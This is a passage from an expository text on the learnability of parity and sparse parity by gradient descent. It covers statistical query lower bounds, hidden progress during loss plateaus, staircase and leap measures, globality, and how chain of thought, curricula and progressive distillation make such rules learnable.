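Each example gives an equation modulo 2. Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 is in the secret subset and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other positions. The answer for a string is the sum, modulo 2, of these values over the positions where the string has a one. With four positions, four examples can be enough to determine the subset.

| String | Answer | Equation (modulo 2) |
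|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |
| 0101 | 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

Adding two equations cancels every unknown that appears in both, because 1 + 1 is 0 modulo 2. The equations for 1100 and 1110 add up to s₃ = 1. The equation for 0110 then gives s₂ = 0, so s₁ = 1 and s₄ = 0. The secret subset therefore consists of positions 1 and 3.

This method, Gaussian elimination, works for any number of positions. For n positions, it needs n equations, none of which follows from the others. Random examples sometimes repeat information, but n + 10 of them determine the subset with a probability of at least 99.9%. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the number of steps grows as n³. For 100 positions, that means about 110 examples and roughly a million steps, which a laptop completes in well under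 a second.

A small network can also compute the answer once someone knows the subset. Let c be the number of ones at the secret positions. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a few of them can produce

max(0, c) − 2 max(0, c − 1) + 2 max(0, c − 2) − …

For c = 0, 1, 2, 3 this gives 0, 1, 0, 1, as required. One neuron per secret position is enough. Barak and colleagues also use neurons whose output is a sine wave of their input, and one such neuron can represent any parity. So neither a shortage of data nor a lack of capacity makes parity hard for a network.

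### A nearly correct subset earns nothing

Suppose the secret subset is {1, 2, 3} and a learner has already found positions 1 and 2. The table compares the true answers with those the learner would get from {1, 2}.

| String | True answer | Answer from {1, 2} | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | No |
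| 110 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | No |

The incomplete subset gives the right answer for exactly half of the strings, which is no better than chance. By the same argument, any two different subsets give the same answer for exactly half of the strings. At least one position belongs to only one of the two subsets, and all the strings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that position. Flipping that bit changes one subset's answer but not the other's, so the two subsets give the same answer for exactly one string in each pair.

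A guess with 49 of the 50 secret positions is therefore no more accurate than a guess with none of them. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so a learner that tries out subsets gets no useful signal until it finds the exact one. In modular addition, by contrast, computing only `a+b` already gets about half of the sums right.

However, gradient descent does not try out subsets, and a partly trained network usually computes something other than a parity, so a proof that gradient descent fails has to cover every function the network might compute during training.

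### How little the gradient depends on the secret

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove a limit of this kind. It is easiest to follow for the squared loss, with the answers written as +1 and −1. The slope for one weight is then the average, over all strings, of

(output − answer) × (change in output per unit change in the weight)

The secret subset affects only the part that contains the answer. That part is the correlation between the answer and the second factor, a function g of the string. Since the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of g's correlations with all 2ⁿ of them add up to the average of g². A function can therefore correlate noticeably with only a few parities, and for a randomly chosen subset the expected squared correlation is the average of g² divided by 2ⁿ.

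Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound:

average over subsets of ‖∇L_S(w) − ∇L̄(w)‖² ≤ G(w)² / 2ⁿ

Here ∇L_S is the slope when S is the secret subset, ∇L̄ is the average slope over all subsets, and G(w) is an upper limit on how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. With 100 positions, the slope typically differs from the average by less than 10⁻¹⁵ of G(w), so gradient descent would move the weights in almost exactly the same direction whichever subset is secret.

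The bound holds for every network design, so adding layers or neurons does not avoid it, but it covers only the exact slope at one setting of the weights. To show that a whole training run fails, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues must also assume that the learner receives each slope with a small error, which may be far smaller than a computer's precision. Under this assumption, a gradient method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

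They also trained a network with ten ReLU neurons for each position, more than enough to represent any parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added positions, and at around 30 positions it did no better than chance within a reasonable time. Gaussian elimination would solve the same problem from about 40 examples.

Parity is hard to learn because the subset is unknown. If the subset always includes every position, a designer can choose a suitable network in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an LSTM, a network that reads a string one symbol at a time, can learn this version.

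### Learning from averages

A *statistical query method* uses only noisy averages over the data, not individual examples. Michael Kearns introduced the idea in the 1990s. A query might request the share of strings in which position 7 is 1 and the answer is also 1, and the reply may be wrong by up to some tolerance τ. Gradient descent with large batches works in much the same way, because each step computes an average over many examples for every weight.

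For parity, most replies are useless. Suppose that, whenever the tolerance allows it, the learner receives the reply that would be correct if the answers were coin tosses. Such a reply rules out only the subsets whose parity correlates with the question by more than τ, and there are at most about 1/τ² of those. To find the secret subset, the learner therefore needs roughly

number of questions ≥ τ² × number of possible subsets

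With 100 positions and a tolerance of 0.001, each question rules out at most a million subsets, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ questions. At a billion questions per second, that takes about 40 million years. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about computation.

Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it works with individual examples. Each example gives an equation that contains exact information about the subset, but averaging over many examples cancels almost all of that information.

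### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the secret subset has only k positions, where k is much smaller than n, so there are roughly nᵏ/k! possible subsets. By the same argument, a statistical query method needs on the order of nᵏ questions if the tolerance stays fixed. The table shows how quickly this grows with k for strings of 50 bits. The last column gives the fewest yes-or-no answers that could distinguish all the subsets.

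| Secret positions | Possible subsets | Fewest examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 11 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 22 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 34 |
| 25 | 130 trillion | 47 |

Increasing the number of secret positions from 3 to 10 only about doubles the information needed to specify them, but it multiplies the number of possible subsets by about 500,000. Researchers can therefore use sparse parity to make the search harder while keeping the rule almost as short.

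Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions. They used two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with unusual activation functions, and a design that multiplies several weighted sums. Each training step used between 1 and 1,024 new random strings, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize.

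All of these networks could learn the rule. For every combination of settings, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of the learning rates tried. Transformers and networks with the minimum number of neurons also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 strings. On these small instances, the number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of n, and the power was larger when there were more secret positions, as the lower bound would suggest. The growth became steeper for longer strings.

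In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. The loss curve alone makes it look as if the network searched at random until it happened to find the rule.

### Random search or slow accumulation

Barak and colleagues recorded the finishing times of a million runs and saw no successes near the start. If the networks had been finding the subset by luck, some would have found it almost immediately. Each attempt in a random search has the same chance of success, so the search is more likely to end on the first attempt than on any later one.

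They also repeated runs with the same initial weights but different training strings. The finishing times were similar, so they depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on chance events during training. Barak and colleagues also widened the network to as many as 3 million neurons. The gains in speed leveled off, whereas a random search should speed up in proportion to the width because it could search more places at once. The main benefit of the extra width was fewer unusually slow runs.

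Their proposed explanation is that the slope contains a faint signal from the first step. A case with five positions and the secret subset {1, 2} is small enough to calculate. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the answer is the product of bits 1 and 2. A single ReLU neuron whose five weights are all 1 is active when at least three of the five bits are +1.

Under the simple loss that Barak and colleagues analyze, the push on each weight is the average of the answer times the corresponding bit, with strings that leave the neuron inactive counting as zero. For position 1, the answer times bit 1 is just bit 2, because any bit times itself is 1. For position 3, it is the product of bits 1, 2 and 3. Going through all 32 strings gives

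push on weights 1 and 2: +3/16

push on weights 3, 4 and 5: −1/16

A single step increases the weights of both secret positions and decreases the others, even though the neuron cannot compute the parity. The neuron takes something like a majority vote, which correlates slightly with many parities, and more strongly with those of fewer positions. Multiplying the answer by a secret bit removes a position from the parity, while multiplying it by any other bit adds one, so the vote correlates more strongly with the product when the bit is secret.

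With more positions, the gap between the two pushes shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting this signal takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples. For 50 positions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is 125,000 examples with four secret positions and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with ten. The signal doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it is far too faint to use for a typical subset of a long string, which includes about half the positions.

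While the loss was flat, Barak and colleagues saw the weights for the secret positions grow steadily. The loss began to fall only when these weights had become larger than all the others. The researchers also tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. During the plateau, this measure rose faster than it did in networks trained on random answers, so it could be used to detect progress while the loss was still flat.

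They proved that a flat curve can hide steady growth in an idealized network. The network divides the positions into k groups, each containing one secret position, then computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. As in the earlier model with two factors, the product rises very slowly at first. With at least three groups, the network spends nearly all its training time at an error of 49% or more, and that share of the time approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

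These experiments give strong evidence for slow accumulation in small instances. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks is more limited because it requires an even number of secret positions, initial weights of equal size with random signs, and batches of at least about nᵏ examples, whereas the experiments also succeeded with one example at a time. In wide networks that raised each neuron's total input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau.

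Sparse parity also produces grokking when the training set is fixed. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on sets of different sizes. With plenty of examples, accuracy on unseen strings rose along with training accuracy, and with very few, the network never learned the rule. At intermediate sizes, it first memorized the training answers and learned the rule much later. More weight decay allowed it to generalize from fewer examples, but too much prevented it from learning at all.

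### What the lower bound covers

Some gradient methods can learn parity, although people sometimes summarize these results as a proof that none can. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn it with a network of reasonable size in a reasonable number of steps. Their result covers every rule that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

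Their network starts with weights chosen to encode the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, instead of random weights. The chosen weights contain no information about the secret subset. Each training example changes some weights that serve as memory, and the rest of the network processes what is stored there. The method tolerates a small amount of noise in the weights, but it fails when training averages over very large batches, because the averages lose the details of single examples.

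Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that the point where the change happens depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ. They limit each component of the slope to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ, so a smaller ρ means finer precision.

- If bρ < 1/8, specially built networks can imitate any efficient learner, so they can learn parity.
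- If bρ² > C log(Tp/δ), gradient descent is no more powerful than a statistical query method. Here T is the number of steps, p the number of weights, δ the allowed difference in error, and C a constant. Parity is then out of reach for any network of reasonable size in a reasonable number of steps.
- Between these two conditions, neither theorem applies.

The range in between is wide. The next table leaves out the factor C log(Tp/δ), which would raise the numbers in the last column further.

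| Precision ρ | Imitation possible for batches below | Lower bound applies to batches above |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) | 128 | 1 million |
| 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) | 2.1 million | 280 trillion |

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a precision of about 2⁻²⁴ for numbers close to 1. At that precision, common batch sizes of a few hundred or a few thousand examples are well within the range where imitation is possible.

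Small batches and fine precision help because they allow a network to recover a single example from an average. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, and the share with some property is measured as 0.37, with an error below 0.005. Then exactly 37 examples have the property. The method uses this to count how many strings in a batch begin with a certain sequence of bits. It makes the sequence longer, drawing a new batch each time, until exactly one string matches, and then reads off the rest of that string. With coarser precision, the count is uncertain and the method no longer works.

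The same applies when every step uses the entire training set of m examples. If the precision ρ is below 1/(8m), a specially built network can imitate any efficient learner that uses m examples. If the precision is coarse enough relative to m, training can't learn more than statistical queries allow.

Abbe and Sandon also prove a version of the lower bound for slopes averaged over all possible strings, with random noise added at each step. The noise can be exponentially small. For long enough strings, networks of reasonable size stay extremely close to 50% accuracy for up to 2^(n/10) steps.

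The positive results don't show that an ordinary network would learn a typical parity with smaller batches. Their networks start from weights that already encode a learning algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use such networks instead of running that algorithm directly. They conjecture that networks with random initial weights fail, even without added noise, whenever the functions such networks compute barely correlate with the target. They also prove that training on one example at a time fails for parity if there is enough noise in the initial weights and the slopes. The failure at around 30 positions in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiment fits the conjecture, but none of these theorems covers every ordinary training run.

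*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gives a lower-bound argument that covers gradients computed from a finite sample. It also shows that parity becomes learnable when training includes intermediate steps, which changes the task.

### Rules that no efficient learner can find

For some rules, a better training method would not help. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali constructed *pseudorandom functions*. Anyone with the short secret key can compute such a function quickly. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish its answers from coin tosses, even one that chooses the inputs. This holds if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on this unproven assumption.

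A pseudorandom function is thus a short rule that a small network can compute but no network can learn from examples in a reasonable time. This includes the specially built networks of Abbe and colleagues, because they learn by simulating another learning algorithm, and no efficient algorithm exists for learning these functions.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that similar limits apply to much simpler rules. If certain problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all small logical formulas, or all networks of simple threshold units with a small fixed number of layers. Abbe and colleagues cite this work to explain why gradient descent can't always find the best weights. If it could, it would learn every rule a computer can calculate efficiently.

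Parity is a cleaner example of conceptual hardness than a pseudorandom function. An efficient method can find the secret subset from the same examples that gradient descent fails to learn from, so the difficulty comes from how gradient descent searches. Every efficient method fails to learn a pseudorandom function, so that failure isn't specific to gradient descent.

*Noisy parity* falls between the two. The task is the same, except that a fixed share of the training answers, chosen at random, are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the secret subset agrees with about 90% of the examples and every other subset with about 50%. A moderate number of examples therefore contains enough information to identify the secret subset, but it is still hard to find.

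Gaussian elimination fails when some answers are wrong, because a single wrong equation can spoil the whole solution. A learner could draw new sets of examples until it gets one without errors. With 100 positions and 10% wrong answers, all 100 equations are correct about once in 38,000 attempts, which is manageable. With 1,000 positions, all 1,000 equations are correct only about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

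No one knows an efficient method for noisy parity, and researchers widely believe that none exists. For the sparse version, they believe that with even a little noise, any learner needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. The security of several cryptographic schemes depends on this assumption. The evidence for it is weaker than for the limit on statistical queries, which is a theorem. The result on pseudorandom functions follows from the existence of one-way functions, but no one has derived the hardness of noisy parity from that alone.

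These wrong answers are different from the noise in Abbe and Sandon's lower bound, which affects the slopes. If the answers contained only that tiny amount of noise, Gaussian elimination would still work.

Wrong answers do much less damage to a method that relies on averages. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on strings of 50 bits with three secret positions and flipped as many as 49% of the training answers. The network still learned the rule, although at this noise level it needed far more steps when the batches were small. Flipping 49% of the answers reduces their correlation with the correct answers to 2%, so detecting the same signal takes about 2,500 times as many examples. Gaussian elimination would almost never succeed on such data, so these networks had not learned to solve linear equations.

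## How a hard rule becomes learnable in steps

Sparse parity is hard for gradient descent because finding some of the secret positions earns almost nothing. A rule that depends on the same positions can be much easier if it also contains simpler terms that lead toward the complicated one. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1:

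product = x₁x₂x₃

staircase = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The three bits are at unknown positions in a string of n bits, so a network has to find them. Their product, x₁x₂x₃, is their parity, and a network that has found only one or two of them still has a mean squared error of 1. For the staircase, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network that always answers 0 has an error of 3, because each term contributes 1. Although the staircase is the longer rule, a network can lower its error by finding one bit at a time. Learning x₁ lowers the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ lowers it to 0.

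### Why one term leads to the next

Finding x₁ also makes x₂ easier to find. The table shows how the push on the weights for bits 1, 2 and 3 changes as a neuron becomes more selective. The values are calculated as in the earlier parity example.

| Strings that activate the neuron | Push in the staircase | Push in the product |
|---|---|---|
| All strings | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Those where bit 1 is +1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
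| Those where bits 1 and 2 are +1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 0, 1/4 |

In the staircase, only bit 1 gets a push at first. Once the neuron is active only when bit 1 is +1, the term x₁x₂ equals x₂ on every string that activates it, so bit 2 gets a push too. Bit 3 then gets one in the same way. In the product, a neuron that already had two bits would easily find the third, but only the faint push that Barak and colleagues identified leads it to the first two.

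Every function of bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. A function has the *merged-staircase property* if its terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new variable. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property because the single-variable terms introduce all four variables before the long product. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it because x₃x₄ adds two new variables at once in any order.

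Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if the function has this property. The converse has exceptions, but they occur with probability 0 when the weights of the function's terms are chosen at random. Methods that fit a weighted sum of fixed features don't benefit from the staircase, and need on the order of n³ examples for either function.

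The theorem assumes random bits, a very wide network, and training that uses each example only once. The function must also depend on a fixed number of bits, however long the strings are.

### The leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to functions with larger gaps between terms. The *leap* of a function is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces, when the terms are in the order that keeps this number as small as possible:

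Leap(f) = min over orders of (max over terms of the number of new variables)

The staircase has a leap of 1, and the product of three bits has a leap of 3. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms introduce one, two and four new variables, so the leap is the largest of these numbers, 4.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on one new example at a time needs about

n^max(Leap − 1, 1) training steps

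ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step involves about n calculations per neuron, so the total time grows as n^max(Leap, 2). The table applies the formula to three functions of the same six variables, with strings of 100 bits and constant factors left out.

| Function | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 |

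Adding a single intermediate term to the six-bit product cuts the estimate by a factor of a million.

In an experiment with 100-bit strings, a network of 300 neurons learned a sum of four products. The products contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the relevant variables. The error fell in four drops with plateaus between them. The network learned the first term in roughly n steps, the next two in roughly n³ steps each, and the last in roughly n⁴. These exponents match the formula, since the later terms introduce four, four and five new variables. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop can therefore occur several times in one run, once for each group of variables the network has to find together.

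The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose starting weights favor no direction, and it allows for rare exceptions. The proof covers only two-layer networks learning a subclass of functions built from nested terms, with inputs that follow a bell curve. It also requires training one layer at a time and keeping the weights within set limits, although the experiments worked without either restriction. For random bits, Abbe and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of about n^Leap, but only for methods that receive noisy correlations instead of single examples.

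Reusing examples should reduce the data needed. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n^max(Leap/2, 1) examples are then enough. For the six-bit product, that would be about a million instead of 10 billion. They leave the analysis of reused examples to later work.

Starting weights can also matter. A network whose starting weights are random signs can efficiently learn the parity of all n bits, which has no secret subset. This guarantee doesn't extend to starting weights drawn from a bell curve.

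A small leap also doesn't guarantee the rest of the rule is easy. In one of Abbe and colleagues' examples, single terms reveal every relevant variable, so the leap is 1, but the function also contains a parity of many of those variables. If the number of variables in the parity grows with the length of the strings, an ordinary network may find them all and still have difficulty computing the parity. The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant inputs, which is only one kind of conceptual hardness. In modular addition, for example, the network always has both relevant inputs but must still find the circles on which to place the numbers.

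### How much must be read together

Transformers often work with words or other symbols, for which products of bits are less natural. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure that applies to any input made of *tokens*, the units a transformer reads. The *globality degree* is the smallest number of tokens that a reader must see together to predict anything useful about the answer. The reader also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. In symbols, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

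I(X[S], token counts; Y) ≥ n^(−c)

for some constant c. Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, Y for the answer, and I for the mutual information, the number of bits that the tokens and counts reveal about the answer. The threshold n^(−c) allows for a weak clue, but rules out one that shrinks exponentially as the input grows.

The parity of k secret positions has globality k if k is at most half the length of the string. Any k − 1 of the bits give no information about the answer, as in the previous section.

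Abbe and colleagues designed the *cycle task* to have the same difficulty without any secret. The input is a list of arrows between numbered points, in random order, and the network has to determine whether two given points are connected. The arrows form either two separate loops of equal length or one loop twice as long. With six points, the two cases could look like this:

- Two loops: 1→2→3→1 and 4→5→6→4
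- One loop: 1→2→3→4→5→6→1

Suppose the question is whether 1 and 4 are connected. The arrows 1→2 and 2→3 appear whether or not they are connected, so these arrows can't answer it on their own. The arrow that leaves 3 does, but only when combined with the first two. With loops of length c, any c − 1 arrows are equally likely in both cases, so the globality is at least c.

A person can solve the task by following the arrows with a finger. A transformer with enough layers can also represent a solution, but that solution is hard to reach through training. In experiments with models of 10, 25 and 85 million weights, the number of training steps grew roughly exponentially with c. The smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps when the loops had seven or more points. Each step used 512 new examples, so with seven-point loops the model had seen about 51 million examples of a 14-point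 puzzle.

Not every task about connections is this hard. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 arrows, a transformer got more than 80% of the answers right after about 2,000 training steps. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it had learned shortcuts instead of following paths. For example, a point with many arrows is more likely to connect to another point, so counting arrows gives a useful guess. They designed the cycle task to remove such clues.

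"How Far Can Transformers Reason?" conjectures that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to do better than chance exactly when the globality stays fixed as the input grows. The paper proves only that they can't when globality grows with the input, and only for a variant of the cycle task with either one long loop or three short ones. The proof assumes random starting weights and limited-precision gradients averaged over all possible inputs. Low globality also does not ensure that a network will master the task, because the conjecture covers only doing better than chance.

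### Writing down intermediate steps

A task with high globality can become easy if the network writes down intermediate results and uses each one to find the next. Researchers call the space for these results a *scratchpad* and the written reasoning a *chain of thought*.

For the cycle task, Abbe and colleagues trained a model to list the points along the path before answering. If there are two loops and the path starts at 1, the correct text is 1, 2, 3, 1, followed by "not connected". To write the next point, the model needs only the current point and the arrow that leaves it. This lowers the globality to 3 for loops of any length, and the model easily learned the task at sizes where direct training had failed. For parity, writing a running product x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on reduces the globality to 2.

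Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, had earlier proved that intermediate answers can make parity learnable. In their version, the answer is the parity of the bits at a secret half of the n positions. The training data include the parity of each pair of neighboring secret bits, then the parity of each pair of those results, and so on up to the final answer. A simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, can learn from these data in a number of updates that grows only as a power of n. By the earlier lower bound, gradient descent on the final answers alone would need exponentially many updates.

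During this training, the network always receives the correct earlier results, which is called *teacher forcing*. When it later has to rely on its own results, an early mistake can cause errors in every later step. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates for the separate steps. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% for each, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

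They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. The model easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate answers, but made no progress without them in more than 2 million training steps. When models learned, their accuracy rose above 95% soon after it first exceeded chance.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki show why the intermediate answers help. Their experiment uses strings of 64 bits with 32 secret positions, so there are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. For each string, the training data contain 31 answers, including the final one, each of which is the product of two earlier values. The network therefore has at most 4,371 pairs to choose from for each answer, and at most about 135,000 for all 31.

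A simple average can identify the right pair. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the product of the two correct bits and their answer is 1 in every example. For an unrelated pair, the product with the same answer is +1 about as often as −1, so its average over 100,000 examples is typically about 0.003 from zero. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with slightly more than n² examples and a suitable step size, a one-layer transformer can find all the right pairs in a single update.

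One part of the network is fixed in advance to turn the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which positions to combine. The proven gap between step-by-step and direct training is largest when the number of examples is exponentially large, and much smaller for more realistic amounts of data.

In the experiments, a model trained only on final answers stayed at chance. A model that received the intermediate answers but had to build on its own earlier results improved at the first levels, then became unstable and never beat chance on the final answer. Training succeeded with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blocked later levels until the earlier ones produced useful values. With the filter, the model learned one level after another, which in theory takes log₂ k updates for k secret positions.

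*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the positive results to the parity of all the input bits. It bounds the error of a transformer that writes out its steps, and this bound is much better than the one for a transformer that answers directly. Earlier work on the parity of all the bits had shown that transformers face a very steep loss landscape, but had not shown that intermediate steps remove the problem.

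The form of the steps can determine whether a model generalizes to longer problems. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on paths of six arrows and tested it on paths of twelve, with 24 points in both cases. It was perfect on the training lengths but failed on the longer paths. They then hid all but the latest step, so that the model had to repeat the same operation each time. This model generalized to the longer paths. With a similar design, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits handled 50 to 55 bits.

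### Changing or ordering the examples

Intermediate answers add information to each example. Another way to help is to leave the answers alone and choose easier inputs.

For parity, strings with few ones are easier. If a string contains a single one, at position 7, the answer is 1 exactly when position 7 is secret. Strings with somewhat more ones also help. If there are ten secret positions and each bit has a 10% chance of being a one, the answer is 1 for about 57% of the strings with a one at a given secret position, but for only 43% of those with a zero there. For any other position, the figure is about 45% in both cases. With strings of 50 bits, simple counting over 10,000 examples reliably reveals all ten positions. The same search takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples, by the earlier estimate, when ones and zeros are equally common.

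Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that the order of the examples can matter even if the data stay the same. Their data mix sparse strings, which have few ones, with ordinary random strings. In some settings, a two-layer network can learn parities of many positions if it sees the sparse strings first. This easy-to-hard order is called a *curriculum*. A fully connected network that sees the same mixture in random order needs more training steps, even if it is wider or deeper.

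*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) applies the idea to tasks that chain several operations, each using the result of the one before. A five-layer transformer was trained first on single operations, then on chains of 2, 4, 8 and 16. By the end of each stage, its loss on chains of that length had fallen to zero. The doubling helps because a network that can handle chains of 8 can compute a chain of 16 by combining two of those shorter chains.

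In another experiment, a transformer trained only on chains of length four failed to learn them, while one trained on a mix of 100,000 examples of lengths one, two and four succeeded. The easier examples helped even though they weren't shown first. A network learns a staircase function in a similar way, since the function's simple terms are present from the start and the network learns them first.

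### Learning from a half-trained network

Another network can also provide the easier signal. In *distillation*, a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger, trained teacher network. In *progressive distillation*, the student learns first from copies of the teacher saved during the teacher's training, then from the finished teacher.

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, using strings of 100 bits with six secret positions. The teacher had 50,000 neurons and the student had 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for almost 10 million steps, then rose to nearly 100% between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. The researchers trained students for a million steps on a copy of the teacher saved at the beginning, middle or end of this rise, and then on the finished teacher. Only the student that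 started with the middle copy, saved at 10.2 million steps, reached 100% accuracy.

A finished teacher gives the same answers as the parity rule, so its answers give the student no more information than the ordinary training data would. The half-trained teacher's mistakes are informative because its answers correlate much more strongly with individual secret bits than with other bits, so the student can find the secret positions one at a time. The researchers had made the teacher's outputs almost all-or-nothing, so the useful signal came from its answers rather than its confidence.

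In the theoretical analysis, the number of examples the student needs to reach a fixed target error grows as 2ᵏn², compared with nᵏ⁻¹ when it learns from the final answers. With n = 100 bits and k = 6 secret positions, and ignoring constant factors, that is 640,000 examples instead of 10 billion. The theory assumes large batches, while the parity experiments used one example at a time.

Panigrahi and colleagues saw a similar effect when small BERT models learned to fill in missing words. On artificial sentences generated by a grammar, the best intermediate copy of the teacher was the one saved when it relied most on the nearest words. Progressive distillation also improved a small model trained on Wikipedia and books, but real text has no known list of secret positions, so the evidence that the student benefits from easier intermediate tasks is less direct.

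### Who supplies the steps

These methods make learning easier partly because some of the search is done outside the network. A person must already know the secret positions to write the intermediate answers for parity. The network still has to find each pair, but the person has divided one impossible search into many small ones. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that there is no need to learn a rule one already knows completely, although training on it may still give a model useful representations for other tasks.

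In the clearest case, Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data include the output of every gate in a Boolean circuit for that function. This includes pseudorandom functions, which no efficient method can learn from inputs and answers alone. This result doesn't break cryptography, because someone without the key could not produce the intermediate outputs. For parity, their method uses a number of intermediate answers proportional to the input length n, and they leave open whether a fixed number would give a similar advantage.

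Choosing or ordering inputs takes less prior knowledge. Someone can sort strings by the number of ones without knowing which positions are secret, but they need to know which strings make this kind of rule easier to learn and have enough of them. For chains of operations, they only need to know which chains are shorter.

Progressive distillation requires no human knowledge of the rule, but it doesn't avoid the search for it. The teacher had 500 times as many neurons as the student and trained for about 10 million steps before its answers became useful. The method reduces training for anyone who needs many small networks or already has the teacher's saved copies. For a single network, the total training includes the teacher's.

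A scratchpad does not seem to be enough without guidance on what to write in it. Abbe and colleagues prove that a transformer with a scratchpad still fails at their three-loop task if training rewards only the final answer. They conjecture that the same holds for other tasks with high globality.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses parity data that already contains the useful steps: some examples include the running products, and others give only the final answer. After training on this mixture, the model is trained with *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. Since the model has already seen the steps written out, reinforcement learning only has to make it use them more often.

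*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can find the steps itself. The task is to follow a path through a graph, which the simplified one-layer transformer they study can't do without intermediate steps. They prove that rewarding only correct final answers leads the model to move along the path one point at a time. It can then follow longer paths than those it trained on.

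This result depends on the data containing enough short paths. A model that hasn't yet learned the method is more likely to reach the right answer when it needs only a few steps, and what it learns from short paths also works on longer ones. As the share of short paths approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible. This may explain why the result doesn't conflict with the negative result for the three-loop task, where every example of a given size requires the same long path and the model has no shorter ones to learn from first.

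## The best solution and the one that training reaches

Training on parity without intermediate steps or easier examples can end far from the best solution the data support. One can measure this gap by comparing gradient descent with an ideal learner that has unlimited computing time and prefers short programs.

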